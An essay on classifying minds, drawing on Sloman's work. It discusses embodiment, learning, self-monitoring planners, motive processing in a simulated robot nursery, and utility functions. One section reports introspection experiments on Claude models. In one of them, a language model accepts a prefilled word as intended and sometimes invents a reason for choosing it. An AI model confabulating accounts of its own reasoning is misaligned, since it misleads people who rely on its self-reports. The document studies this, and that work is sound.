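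Sloman wrote in 1978 that a program with a more complete grasp of our concepts would have to be part of a system that could move about in space and handle objects. In a 2007 note he criticised his earlier work on vision for concentrating on structures and neglecting processes, including those that are possible but not happening. When we look at a door, for example, we can see that it could swing open and that a chair would stop it halfway.

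However, Sloman (2011) argued in *Comments on “The Emulating Interview... with Rick Grush”* that radical embodied theories, which explain thought mainly through the body's interaction with the world, don't apply to all cognition. He was responding to an interview with Grush, a philosopher who explains much of cognition through internal models of the body and its surroundings. The theorem prover seems to support Sloman's view, if its search for a proof counts as cognition.

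### Logical inference

A theorem prover draws conclusions by checking the form of sentences. Given "Every square is a rectangle" and "This tile is a square", it matches the word "square" in the two sentences and derives "This tile is a rectangle". It could do the same with invented words, since the derivation doesn't depend on what "square" means. Sloman (1971) warned that the success of such tests for validity had led some people to forget that validity itself depends on what the sentences mean. A system might also recognise a valid inference without matching sentences, as people do with his diagrams of circles.

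It is therefore harder than it looks to say which systems can make logical inferences. POPEYE's guess about the missing letter shows the difficulty. If the picture shows a word that the program knows, and only one such word has E, X and T in those positions, the missing letter must be an I. That step is as valid as any step in a theorem prover. But the picture might show a word that the program doesn't know, or the program might have misread the X, so its conclusion about the picture is only a good guess. Sloman thought this was normal. He considered philosophers' traditional interest in what we can prove beyond doubt largely irrelevant to real life, where a perceiver has to trade reliability against speed.

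If each guest at a table has one chair and each chair has one plate in front of it, there must be as many plates as guests. In later notes to his book, Sloman said that children often discover this kind of necessity at five or six. A logic program might derive it from axioms, but he found it wholly implausible that children do so, and he added that neuroscience could not yet explain how a brain does it. A yes-or-no entry for inference would put the child and the program in the same class, and only a survey of designs could show that they reach the conclusion in different ways.

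### Movements, beliefs and wants

A system can respond to other agents without representing what they think. A fly that takes off when a hand approaches only has to detect that something is rapidly getting larger in its field of view.

Scrub jays hide food, and a jay that hid food in front of another jay will often come back alone and move it. The bird may represent that its rival knows where the food is, or it may follow a rule, such as moving any food it hid when another jay was present. Since both explanations predict the same behaviour, an experimenter has to vary what the rival can see. If a screen blocks the rival's view of one of two hiding places, a jay that represents the rival's knowledge should move only the food that the rival saw it hide. A sceptic can always answer with a more complicated rule, perhaps about lines of sight, but if each new experiment requires another rule, the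 explanation in terms of knowledge starts to look simpler.

The difference between tracking a person's movements and representing her beliefs and wants is easier to specify in a machine. For example, Maria leaves a box on shelf A in a warehouse, and a robot moves it to shelf B while she is at lunch. If the robot only tracks movements, it can measure her speed and direction when she returns, predict where she will be in two seconds, and keep out of her way. If it represents what she believes and wants, it can predict before she moves that she will go to shelf A, and tell her to try shelf B.

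To make this prediction, the robot has to store the statements that the box is on shelf B and that *Maria believes* it is on shelf A. A statement about a belief has another statement inside it, so the robot needs structural states. It also has to keep Maria's belief apart from its own, or it will go to the wrong shelf itself.

Yampolskiy suggests a less demanding criterion, by which one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. In a normal week, when nobody moves the boxes, a robot could meet this standard by learning that people go to the shelf where their box is, but its prediction would fail on the day Maria's belief was false.

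### Architecture or equipment?

These four dimensions may seem out of place in a classification based on how minds are built. Wheels, for instance, don't process information. Yampolskiy gives this view some support by classifying minds separately by design, knowledge and embodiment. He treats sensors and manipulators as embodiment, so a single mind design could control any number of them. A person also doesn't become a different kind of mind when she closes her eyes and sits still. Inference and the modelling of other agents could be skills rather than part of a mind's design, since people get better at both with practice.

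The best argument for calling the differences architectural is that adding equipment is not enough to give a system new abilities. A theorem prover connected to a camera would receive a stream of numbers that none of its parts could use. To see, it would need several levels of interpretation, ways for those levels to guide and interrupt one another, and a means of dropping outdated beliefs. These are all parts that process information or connections between such parts, so they belong to the architecture by definition. For some minds, even the body might belong to it. Goertzel's classification, as Yampolskiy reports it, includes "body-centered" minds, which consist of patterns that emerge between a physical system and its environment and so could not exist without the body.

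Sloman's 1978 remarks suggest a difference in architecture rather than skill, but not conclusively. He thought POPEYE and similar programs fell short of people mainly because of huge differences in the amount and organisation of their knowledge, and because they lacked processes to do with motives and emotions. The amount of knowledge could be a matter of skill, but its organisation is much closer to architecture.

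Connection to an environment makes most sense as an architectural dimension if it refers to the machinery for using a sensor rather than the sensor itself. Plugging in or unplugging a camera doesn't change that machinery. The case for movement is weaker, because a clockwork toy can move without any such machinery. Whether gaining inference is an architectural change depends on what the system could already do. A student who takes a logic course can already store and combine statements, so the course adds a skill, whereas a thermostat would need new parts. The case for modelling other agents is strongest, because no improvement in a warehouse robot's tracking would enable it to keep another agent's beliefs apart from its own.

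## Learning and self-monitoring

A student who takes a logic course becomes better at drawing inferences, and so would a thermostat that an engineer rebuilt as a theorem prover. Yampolskiy's list has one label, "Fixed VS Re-programmable", for both kinds of change. Its label "Self-aware VS Not Self-Aware" is closely related, because a system can hardly improve its own methods without some information about how they have been working.

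"Re-programmable" and "able to learn" have slightly different meanings. A washing machine that accepts new programs from an engineer is reprogrammable, but it learns nothing from washing clothes. A heating controller with fixed instructions learns from experience if it times how long the house takes to warm up. It is unclear from Yampolskiy's label who does the reprogramming. In the 1978 book, Sloman was mainly interested in systems that build, test and modify their own procedures, so he may well have had learning in mind.

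### What changes when a system learns

We can classify kinds of learning by what they change in the system, which may be a stored number, a stored fact, a procedure, the available concepts or the architecture itself. This classification is a reconstruction, although Sloman discusses most of these changes in different places.

The heating controller adjusts how many minutes before seven o'clock it starts the boiler. If it starts 30 minutes before and the house isn't warm until ten past, it changes the number to 40 for the next day. With enough cold mornings its estimate may become very accurate, but, like the thermostat, it can't detect that the house is warming slowly because a window is open.

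A warehouse robot can store a fact after receiving a single message, such as "Aisle 4 is closed until Friday". Several procedures can use that fact, whereas the controller's number is useful for only one calculation. The robot can plan a route around the aisle, answer a worker who asks about it, and return to its old route on Friday.

HACKER, a program that the American computer scientist Gerald Sussman described in 1975, learned by changing procedures. It wrote short programs for stacking toy blocks, ran them and repaired the ones that failed. For example, a program for moving a block fails if another block is on top of it, and one repair is to add an instruction to clear the top first. The new instruction also helps the program move blocks it has never moved before.

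Learning a new concept is harder. In his paper on metacognition, Sloman described a learner who finds that some objects behave differently for no visible reason. For example, two grey bars have the same size and weight, but only one attracts nails. The learner can store a fact about each bar, but to explain the difference it has to suppose that one bar has a property it can't observe, which we call magnetism. It can't define this property in terms of colour, size and weight. Allowing undefined terms enormously increases the number of theories the learner could consider, and in 2008 Sloman knew of no AI work that modelled how a learner extends its theory and its concepts together. He suggested that a learner might narrow the search by monitoring what it does and doesn't know.

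A system can change its architecture by gaining a new component or a new connection between components. A robot that plans and acts, for example, might acquire a process that watches the planner. Sloman thought that people's higher levels of control develop in roughly this way over many years. He objected to researchers who define an architecture as fixed, because their definition rules out such development. His group's programming toolkit let a running system edit the rules connecting its parts, so in principle the system could grow its own architecture, but he reported that only his colleague Catriona Kennedy had tried anything of the kind.

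The label "can learn" applies to all of these systems, so we can predict very little from it about what any of them could learn next. For example, a heating controller might be able to learn but never learn to cope with an open window, however much experience it gets. We would have to look at its design to find this out, because if we knew only that it can learn, we might expect it to cope.

Yampolskiy's way of counting minds also hides these differences. He argues that copying a mind and changing its favourite number gives a new mind and that, taken to an extreme, learning anything new does too. This is harmless in a proof that there are infinitely many minds, but it is not much use in a classification based on design, because it treats memorising a telephone number and acquiring the ability to monitor one's own plans as equal changes.

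The five kinds overlap. Sloman's store of facts includes routes and recipes, which a system can read as descriptions or follow as procedures. He also describes a kind of learning that doesn't clearly fit any of the five. A system that repeatedly has trouble finding information it already has may need to reorganise its index. It can then use what it already knew, though it has gained no new information about the world and no new method.

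As with serial and parallel processing, the classification depends on which virtual machine we describe. Training an artificial neural network changes only the numerical strengths of the connections between its units. Yet the trained network may answer questions about French history or do long division, so at a higher level it may have learned facts and procedures. Someone who looked only at the connection strengths would put it in the same class as the heating controller.

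### The monitors in Sloman's 1978 design

In Chapter 6 of his 1978 book, Sloman sketched a mechanism that could pursue several purposes at once and take advantage of things it wasn't looking for. He thought it would need a good deal of information about itself.

Some of this information is about why the system is doing what it is doing. When the central process starts an action, it records the purposes behind it in what Sloman called a process-purpose index. He gives the example of somebody playing two games of chess with the same strategy. If one opponent makes a move that defeats the strategy, the player has to abandon it in that game but not in the other. The player therefore needs a record of which game each use of the strategy belongs to, not just an entry for "using strategy S". The index also helps if the system achieves a purpose by accident, because the system can then find any other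 actions it started for that purpose and stop those that don't also serve a purpose it hasn't yet achieved.

Other information comes from monitors, which are processes that run alongside the system's main activities and check for particular events. A general-purpose monitor applies a cheap test all the time, such as checking whether anything is moving in the visual field. A special-purpose monitor looks for something that matters to the current task. Somebody simplifying an equation, for instance, has to avoid dividing by zero, and Sloman points out that zero can be heavily disguised, as it is here:

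a² + (a + b)(b − a) − b²

The middle term multiplies out to b² − a², so the terms cancel to zero. A monitor that looked only for the symbol "0" would miss this. To detect it, the monitor must be able to do some algebra, perhaps as much as the process it is checking. This kind of self-monitoring therefore takes far more than adding a simple alarm to an existing system.

Another process examines records of earlier events. It might find a common cause for a long series of failures and change the procedure responsible. Sloman noted that the records would need to contain more than seemed relevant when the system made them, because nobody can tell in advance which details will explain a later failure. In a later addition to the online text, he warned that searching the records for accidental lessons can seriously drain a system's resources.

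A system that learns has to distinguish mistakes in its own procedures from failures caused by the environment. If a robot drops a cup because somebody bumped its arm, it shouldn't change the way it grips cups. Sloman concluded that any organism that learns, even a newborn baby, "must have a rudimentary concept of 'self'".

This conclusion seems too strong. The heating controller changes its number whether the house was cold because of a bad estimate or because somebody left a window open. It sometimes learns the wrong thing, but it still learns without any concept of itself. Sloman's argument works better for systems that repair their procedures, since they have to detect whether anything needs repair. But even such a system could separate failures caused by its procedures from other failures without having much of what we would ordinarily call a concept of self.

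Sloman called his specification "ludicrously brief" and said that programmers could not build the system from it. The chapter gives good reasons why a flexible system would benefit from monitors, but it isn't evidence that the human mind contains these particular ones.

### A planner that repeats a failed step

One of the general-purpose monitors in the chapter looks for "I've been here before" situations. Sloman doesn't work through an example, but we can imagine one in which a robot has to fetch a box from a storeroom.

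The robot's planner finds that the shortest route goes through door A and that the usual way to open a door is to push it. The robot pushes, but the door stays shut. The planner then makes a new plan from the robot's current position. The shortest route and the usual way to open a door have not changed, so the robot pushes again. Each plan is reasonable given the information the planner uses, but the robot may stay there until its battery runs out.

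Suppose we add a process that records each attempt. The first entry gives the step (push door A), its purpose (get into the storeroom) and the result (door still shut). After the second attempt, a monitor compares the new entry with the old one, finds that they match, and interrupts the planner. The central process marks pushing as having failed for this purpose and looks for another method. It might try pulling the door, taking a longer route through door B or asking somebody for help.

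The level of detail in the record is crucial. If the process stored raw camera images, motor currents and the time, no two entries would match exactly, and the monitor would never detect the repetition. If it stored only "tried to open a door", the monitor might stop the robot from opening a second door that wasn't stuck. Sloman wrote that "the same state as before" can mean so many things that no single procedure could test for all of them, so a general monitor would have to look for a few simple kinds of repetition. The monitor also depends on memory, and he observed that people often tell the same joke to the same person because they have no record of having told it before.

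Repetition is sometimes useful. A robot hammering a nail repeats the same action, and the nail goes in a little further each time. The monitor therefore has to detect progress as well as repetition. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman points out that a system has to combine many details into a summary it can store and reuse before it can detect that it is no closer to solving its problem.

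A much simpler program could produce the same behaviour at door A by counting the attempts at each step, changing to another method after two failures, and resetting the count whenever it moved on to a different step. But if door B is locked too, and each plan sends the robot back to the other door after one push, the counter keeps resetting and never reaches two. A monitor that compares the whole sequence can detect that the robot is going back and forth.

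The robot can also learn from its records later. If pushing fails at door A every day but works everywhere else, the robot should store a fact about door A. If pushing fails at every door with a certain kind of handle, it should change its procedure for opening doors. If door A was locked only once, it should probably do neither.

### How much self-monitoring counts

Almost any program checks some of its own states. For example, a program that compares the values in two registers (small storage locations in a processor) is using information about itself. Sloman accepts that this is a kind of introspection, but if we count it as self-awareness, every non-trivial program and living organism will be self-aware, and dividing systems into self-aware and not self-aware will distinguish almost none of them.

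Sloman proposed a stricter standard for non-trivial introspection. One part of the system must observe other parts while they are running. It must describe what it observes in fairly high-level terms, such as "working on a difficult problem", rather than as the contents of a register. It must also store these descriptions in a lasting form that the system can use for several purposes. Unlike the robot with the counter, the robot with the attempt record meets this standard in a small way, since its record lasts and helps it both change methods and learn.

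These requirements are separate, so the yes-or-no label again hides differences. A system could keep detailed records but never read them, or have a monitor that stops a process without recording it. Monitoring can also be mutual instead of top-down. Kennedy designed a system for detecting intruders in software in which several monitors watch the main program and one another. Each can repair the others, so an intruder has to disable all of them at once to avoid detection.

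No system can monitor everything about itself, because the monitoring would also need monitoring, and so on without end. In chapter 10 of the 1978 book, Sloman gives several more ordinary reasons why information may never reach the processes that make a system's main decisions. A process may keep its results in a private workspace, or in a temporary one that other results soon overwrite. Information may also be in a lasting store but missing from the index, or the system may lack the concepts to interpret it. For example, a child who has never learned about grammatical categories can't be aware of matching a verb to its subject, even while doing it correctly. Sloman therefore thought it more important to explain how anything becomes accessible than why so much doesn't.

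Making more information accessible can also change the processes being observed. Sloman's example is an operating system, which manages the flow of data between a computer and its devices. If we ask it to print a report on all the traffic, the report adds to the traffic. For this reason, and because many internal processes have no effect on output, he thought behaviour would often be a poor guide to what goes on inside.

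### Self-monitoring and conscious experience

In 1978 Sloman suggested defining consciousness in terms of this kind of access. Roughly, a system is conscious of whatever information is available to its central decision-making processes, and self-conscious to the extent that this includes information about itself. By this definition, an experienced driver who changes gear without thinking isn't conscious of the information used to do it, because that information doesn't reach the central processes.

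Sloman was later much less willing to use the word "consciousness". He argued that people's intuitions about it are inconsistent. For instance, they say that a sleepwalker is unconscious, but also that she must see the door handle to open the door, and that nobody can see something without being conscious. In 2010 he wrote that the notion was too ill-defined to be worth discussing in science, except to explain why. He found self-awareness easier to discuss because we can specify what information a system has about itself and how it uses that information.

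Conscious experience, in the sense that interests many philosophers, is what it is like for someone to taste coffee or feel a pain. It could conceivably occur without much self-monitoring. An animal might feel pain while having no record of its own reasoning, and a computer that keeps a detailed log of its processes might feel nothing. A designer can examine a computer's program to find out whether it keeps and uses such a log, but this won't show whether the computer feels anything unless we already accept a theory that connects self-monitoring with feeling.

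The 1984 dimension can therefore classify self-monitoring but not conscious experience. Sloman would probably not have considered this a loss, because he held that if we could fully explain every other mental ability, no substantive question about consciousness would remain. The dimension doesn't depend on this further philosophical claim.

Apart from the question of experience, "self-aware" is also ambiguous about what kind of information a system has about itself. Sloman distinguished information about one's internal processes from information that other people could also have, such as where one is or whether one is smiling. A satellite navigation device computes its own location very precisely, but we wouldn't normally group it with the robot that monitors its planner. The dimension is more useful if it covers only internal processes.

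A person or robot can be wrong about what is going on inside it. Some philosophers have held that we can't be mistaken about how things seem to us. Sloman thought this was true only in the trivial sense that a voltmeter can't be mistaken about what voltage it is showing, though the reading may be wrong. He mentioned schizophrenia as a case in which people may attribute their own thoughts to an outside cause.

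### Testing a language model's reports

Language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, make this problem unusually hard. They learn from a great deal of writing in which people describe their thoughts and feelings, so a model can convincingly describe an inner state whether or not it can detect one. To test such a report, researchers need independent evidence of what is happening inside the model.

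Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way to do this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested the company's Claude models. He recorded the activity inside a model as it processed a request about a particular word, then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern that roughly represented the concept. In an unrelated conversation, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought. He added the pattern to the model's internal activity during that conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

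The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective strength and inserted the pattern about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers. In 100 control trials without an injected pattern, it never reported one. In the successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own earlier text.

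This is fairly good evidence that the model's report sometimes depends on the internal state it describes. However, the success rate is low, and an artificially inserted pattern is very different from anything that normally happens in the model. A mechanism that detects unusual activity might help the model in this experiment without giving it access to its ordinary reasoning. Lindsey described the ability as highly unreliable and did not establish what mechanism produced it.

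In another experiment he put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. It usually said that the word was a mistake. But if he had also injected the matching concept into its activity before the word appeared, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal activity, much as Sloman's monitors use a record. Such a check can go wrong, as it did when the model accepted an intention it had never had.

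It is harder to say whether Opus 4.1 meets Sloman's stricter standard. Its reports use high-level terms, such as the name of a concept, and the results of its earlier processing remain available while it writes later words. But the model uses those same results as working memory whenever it produces text, and Lindsey's experiments don't identify a separate part that observes the rest. The weaker reading requires only that a system detect and describe some of its internal states, which the model does about a fifth of the time under favourable conditions. A simple division between self-aware and not self-aware can't record that result. A classification that included reliability and listed which internal states a system can detect would describe the model much better.

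## Motives, conflicts between motives, and plans

The robot at door A recorded what each of its attempts was for, but its only purpose was to get into the storeroom. Yampolskiy's remaining four labels matter most for systems with several purposes. They classify systems by whether their goals can conflict, whether they have motives about their own motives, whether they can save a goal for later, and whether they can change a plan while carrying it out.

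Sloman described the mechanisms behind these divisions before and after 1984. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) used the term "motive-generator" for a mechanism that creates new motives when certain conditions occur. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) traces a motive in much more detail, from its first appearance to the action it produces. Beaudoin wrote most of it at Birmingham, developing Sloman's ideas. Because it came seven years after the chapter, it is better evidence of how the four divisions could work together in one design than of what Sloman meant by each in 1984.

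### Many motives and no top goal

The psychologist Ulric Neisser once criticized programs that simulated human thinking, arguing that almost everything people do serves several motives at once. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, largely accepted this in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He agreed that most existing programs seemed to have a single top-level goal, and he wanted to remove this difference between programs and people.

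Beaudoin and Sloman likewise denied that we can explain human behaviour by one top goal from which all the others derive. They used "motivator" for anything in a system that tends to produce, modify or select actions in light of the system's beliefs. The term includes motives, motive generators, and motive comparators, which select between competing motives.

Some motives derive from others. If someone wants to catch the five o'clock train only because she wants to get home, she stops wanting to catch it when a friend offers her a lift. But she may want to stay healthy and to stay on good terms with her friends, each for its own sake. When these two motives conflict, there may be no further goal behind both that she could use to choose between them.

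A system with one top goal can have conflicts too. A chess program may have to choose between defending its queen and attacking the enemy king. In principle it can choose the move that makes winning more likely, although it may not have time to work out which move that is. Beaudoin and Sloman accepted that handling interactions between the subgoals of a single goal requires some of the same machinery as handling conflicts between independent motives.

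This helps interpret the obscure label "goal consistency vs goal selection". If the label separates systems whose goals never conflict from systems that have to choose between goals, the chess program belongs in the second group, even though all its goals derive from a single goal. Yampolskiy's list leaves out the separate question of whether a further goal can settle a conflict.

### The robot nursery

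Beaudoin and Sloman proposed testing their ideas in a simulated nursery, which Sloman had first described in an unpublished manuscript in 1986. The "nursemaid" is an intelligent machine that looks after robot babies. It stands outside the nursery and can't move, so it acts through several simple robot nannies, which report problems and carry out its instructions.

Fences and walls divide the nursery into areas, and ditches surround it. The babies can fall into the ditches, run out of battery charge or become ill. If an area gets crowded, they may start hitting one another. The nannies can see through fences but not walls, can't communicate with each other, and need the nursemaid's permission to move between some parts of the nursery. The nannies' batteries also run down, and carrying something drains them faster.

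Even one baby can produce conflicting goals. The infirmary is in area 2 and the recharge point is in area 4, so a baby that is both injured and low on charge needs to be in two places. The nursemaid also has a separate disposition to care for each baby, and others to keep the nannies working.

In the scenario that Beaudoin and Sloman describe, three problems come up in quick succession.

| Time | Source of the signal | Problem | Intensity |
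|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The nursemaid itself | Area 2 has four babies, one more than is safe | 3 |
| 14 | A nanny | A baby in area 1 has a low battery | 4 |
| 16 | The nursemaid itself | An old baby is missing | 5 |

### From a signal to an adopted goal

The first stage is the creation of a motive. A generator in the nursemaid compares the number of babies in each area with the safe limit of three. When it finds four in area 2, it sends a signal, and the nursemaid can respond by forming the goal of moving one. The generator doesn't calculate whether moving a baby would be worth the trouble, and Sloman later argued that a motive need not serve any reward. The generator also ignores what the other generators are doing. With many generators working separately, clashes are almost inevitable, so this stage makes the division between consistent goals and goal selection important.

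The new motive must then get the nursemaid's attention. Beaudoin and Sloman assume a filter that blocks weak signals while the nursemaid is busy with something important. The filter uses a motive's *insistence*, a quick, rough measure of its importance and urgency. In the nursery, insistence depends on the signal's intensity, which the sender works out by simple rules. For example, a nanny sends a stronger signal the closer a baby gets to a ditch.

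The filter's threshold can vary. Suppose the threshold is usually 2 but rises to 6 while the nursemaid is rescuing a baby from a ditch. The low-battery signal, at 4, would normally get through, but not during the rescue. The filter will sometimes make mistakes because it has to be fast. Assessing every signal carefully would use up the time and processing power that the filter is supposed to protect.

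A motive that gets through can receive a fuller assessment. Beaudoin and Sloman list four things to consider:

- importance, which may come from the goal itself or from another goal that it serves
- urgency, which concerns what the system loses by waiting
- cost, in time, planning and other resources
- opportunity, meaning that the present situation makes the goal cheaper to achieve

A goal that serves something very important may not be very important itself. Even if a trip is important, missing a train matters little when another leaves ten minutes later. Urgency also takes different forms. At a quarter to five, someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes before it is too late. A student who loses five points for each day an essay is late can still hand it in tomorrow for a lower mark. Urgency does not always rise steadily, since someone who misses the season for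 planting seeds can wait for the next one.

Comparing motives is the stage that depends most directly on goal selection. In the scenario, the nursemaid deals with the crowding in area 2 before the low battery, although the battery signal is more intense. Beaudoin and Sloman don't explain this order, but it is consistent with their design, in which intensity helps a motive get attention but doesn't alone determine what happens next. The nursemaid adopts the goal of reducing the crowding and tells a nanny to move one baby from area 2 to area 1.

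The nursemaid also has to decide what to think about, because it usually can't assess one goal and plan for another at the same time. Beaudoin and Sloman call this deliberation scheduling. If a baby is at the edge of a ditch, the nursemaid shouldn't estimate exactly how long a rescue plan would take to make, because it could use that time to make the plan.

### Holding a goal over

A system that acts on its goals immediately may have several goals and still be unable to choose a good time for each. Beaudoin and Sloman mention Prolog, a programming language in which the computer answers questions by trying to prove a series of goals in the order it finds them. Unless a programmer adds further controls, it can't postpone a goal that looks difficult.

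A nursemaid that can postpone its more important goal can sometimes save a baby. Suppose two babies need recharging and only one nanny is free. The younger baby will run out of charge in 10 minutes and takes 8 minutes to recharge. The older one has 30 minutes left and takes 15 minutes to recharge. The nursemaid prefers older babies, other things being equal, so recharging the older one is the more important goal. If the nursemaid acts on that goal first, the younger baby will run out of charge while the nanny is busy. If it postpones that goal, the nanny can recharge the younger baby by minute 8 and the older one by minute 23.

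To postpone a goal, a system has to store it, specify when to return to it, and detect when that time has come. In the nursery scenario, the nursemaid discovers that a baby is missing and asks each nanny to report on its area. It also arranges to send a nanny to search if the baby is still missing a little later. Meanwhile, it goes back to dealing with the low battery. In effect, it has created a temporary motive generator that will fire once the time has passed, but only if the baby hasn't turned up.

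Meanwhile, a second baby's battery is also running low, and the nursemaid pays no attention to it. This isn't postponement, because the nursemaid hasn't arranged to deal with the problem later. Someone who saw only that the baby got no help couldn't tell whether the nursemaid had postponed the goal, rejected it or never considered it, but the difference would matter as soon as a nanny became free.

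The nursery example suggests that a system is "able to delay goals" if it can postpone a goal in view of its other goals and return to it when conditions change. This reading is more useful than one that covers every kind of waiting, which would include a washing machine with a timer or a printer that holds a document until it has finished the one before. Neither machine decides to wait because of something else it is trying to achieve.

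### Making a plan and changing it

Once the nursemaid has adopted a goal, it needs a plan. It can retrieve one it already has or construct a new one, and it need not fill in every detail. It might work out only the first few steps, or solve only the hardest part of the problem. For instance, it can send a nanny to another area and let the nanny choose the route. This saves the nursemaid some thinking, but the nanny doesn't know which areas are crowded, so it may carry the baby through a dangerous one.

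The nursemaid also needs a usable plan whenever time runs out. Many planning programs of the period gave no answer until they had finished. Beaudoin and Sloman wanted a planner whose answers improve the longer it works, so that the nursemaid would still have a rough plan if interrupted. It could then at least send a nanny in the right direction and work out the rest on the way.

In the scenario, the nursemaid considers side effects when it plans for the low battery. It tells one nanny to take the baby from area 1 to the recharge point in area 4. Because this might overcrowd area 4, it tells another nanny to move a baby from there to area 3. Then, with still no news of the missing baby, the nursemaid infers that the baby may be in the only part of the nursery it hasn't checked, and sends a nanny there.

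A static plan would be dangerous in this nursery. If a baby walked away from a ditch on its own, a nanny following such a plan would still go to rescue it. With a dynamic plan, the nursemaid can use new information to drop the plan if the baby is already safe, change it if the nanny reports a failure, or suspend it while something more urgent happens. When the nursemaid returns to a suspended plan, it has to check that the assumptions behind it still hold. Otherwise it may carry on with a plan that made sense only before the interruption.

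The nursemaid therefore needs something like the process-purpose index in Sloman's 1978 design, so that it can cancel instructions meant only to save a particular baby if that baby dies. The death also creates a new goal, because a dead baby makes the others more likely to fall ill and a nanny has to remove it.

Some programs fit neither side of the division between static and dynamic plans. Beaudoin and Sloman discuss a system by R. J. Firby (1987) that has several ready-made solutions for each goal. It tries them until one works, none is left or the goal no longer applies. It can switch solutions during execution, but it never constructs a new plan. Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi plays an arcade game without any plan of this kind, by proposing possible responses to the current situation and picking one. A classification would have to separate systems that make plans from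 those that don't before dividing the plans into static and dynamic.

### When one motive disturbs another

The nursemaid notices that the baby is missing while it is planning what to do about the low battery. It can do this because some of its processes keep monitoring the nursery while others plan. The new motive interrupts the planning, which resumes after the nursemaid has asked the nannies for their reports.

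Sloman and Croucher argued in 1981 that a process serving one motive may be disturbed when a generator creates another, or when the system finds or imagines that some other motive has been satisfied or frustrated. They thought that to understand emotions, we would need to understand these interactions and the architecture that makes them possible. The interactions also matter for the classification, because we can't predict how a system will behave from a list of its motives alone. Two nursemaids could have the same motives but differ in how easily one motive can interrupt work on another.

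The filter is quick and makes mistakes, so a motive that the nursemaid has already considered and rejected can keep interrupting it. Nannies may also report the same problem many times, so the nursemaid needs to keep track of what it has decided. But it can't ignore every repeated report, because the situation may have changed since the last one.

### Motives about motives

A nanny might keep reporting a baby that the nursemaid can't reach in time. Each report would pass the filter and lead the nursemaid to form, assess and reject the goal of saving that baby. If the nursemaid had only ordinary motives, it might repeat this while the other babies wait. A meta-motive to stop forming that goal could lead it to raise the filter's threshold for those reports.

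A motive comparator isn't enough to give a system meta-motives. A designer could build in a fixed rule that a baby near a ditch always comes before a baby with a low battery. The rule would decide between two motives, but the nursemaid would have no motives about its own motives. A meta-motive is itself a motive, so the system can compare it with others, postpone it or make a plan to satisfy it. Someone who wants to stop wanting cigarettes, for example, might plan a route home that avoids the shop where she buys them.

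Beaudoin and Sloman say that the nursemaid has "meta-motivators", such as solving urgent problems quickly and avoiding resource-intensive plans. These influence how it deliberates, but they are weak examples of motives about motives. Avoiding resource-intensive plans is a preference about plans, and a designer could implement it as a fixed rule. To have meta-motives in the stricter sense, the nursemaid would have to be able to represent its own motives and want to change them, and the proposal leaves open whether it can.

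*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes something closer to the stricter sense. It uses a framework called MetaMo, in which an agent first assesses what a situation means for its goals and then decides what to do. Two "overgoals" influence how the agent's ordinary goals develop. One favours a stable identity and respect for safety limits, and the other favours exploration and openness to revision. Both concern the agent's own goals, but the framework supplies them in advance, whereas a person can form a new wish about one of her wishes at any time.

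Of the four dimensions, this one depends most on self-monitoring. A system can use a simple rule to choose between two goals, but it can't want to be rid of a goal unless it has some information that the goal is its own. This dimension therefore overlaps with self-monitoring, although a system could monitor its motives in detail without wanting to change any of them.

### Limited resources in a changing world

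In *Emotions*, a message to an online discussion group, Sloman (1990) argued that agents need the mechanisms he and Croucher had discussed if they have limited resources, have many frequently changing sources of motivation, and live in a complex world that they largely can't predict. He argued that emotional states are an incidental result. He credited the main idea to Simon.

Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish the nursemaid's internal limits, such as being unable to plan for many goals at once, from external ones, such as being unable to be in two places. External limits are enough to make goals clash. Even a nursemaid that could think instantly would have to choose between two babies heading for ditches on opposite sides if no other nursemaid was free. But it would need no attention filter and no schedule for its deliberation. The nursemaid has to be selective about which goals it considers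 because of its internal limits.

In a perfectly predictable nursery, the nursemaid could work out a timetable before the babies arrived and give each nanny a static plan. It would still have to choose between goals and schedule some before others, but it could do so in advance. This is impossible in a changing environment, where babies arrive, wander off and get injured while the nursemaid is thinking, and it can't see everything that happens. The ability to interrupt and revise plans becomes very valuable there.

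The argument for meta-motives is weaker. A designer could give the nursemaid a fixed rule for ignoring hopeless cases, and another for preferring plans that need few resources, without making it want anything about its own motives. This might work well until a situation arose that the designer hadn't expected. A system with limited resources in a changing world has a reason to control its motives, but that doesn't settle whether it should use meta-motives or fixed rules.

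Pengi is a more general difficulty for Sloman's argument. It has no planner like the nursemaid's, yet it copes with a fast-moving game in which the player has to fight and escape from bees. Beaudoin and Sloman replied that Pengi considers only actions that relate to its immediate surroundings, whereas the nursemaid receives reports from all over the nursery and must decide which problems to work on. They added that people can't always solve a problem instantly, even when things are moving quickly. Their reply is reasonable but untested. Beaudoin was still implementing the model when they wrote the proposal, so they had no results showing that a nursemaid with their machinery would save more babies than a simpler one.

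### Could one ranking replace all the motives?

Many economists and decision theorists would say that the nursemaid needs only one utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and that it should choose the action whose outcomes score highest on average. This is easy to imagine because Beaudoin and Sloman describe the nursemaid's role as looking after the well-being of as many babies as possible, which sounds rather like a single top goal.

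Suppose we give each baby a weight according to its age, speed and health, and define the utility of an outcome as the total weight of the babies that survive. The nursemaid then has to choose between two rescues with its only free nanny. A baby with a weight of 3 is near a ditch, and help would raise its chance of survival from 50% to 90%. A baby with a weight of 2 has a low battery, and help would raise its chance from 20% to 90%. The expected gains are:

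- baby near the ditch: 3 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.2
- baby with a low battery: 2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 1.4

The nursemaid should help the baby with the low battery. On this view, the apparent conflict between two independent motives was just a calculation the nursemaid had not yet done. The method can also handle delays and changes of plan if we rank whole courses of action instead of single goals.

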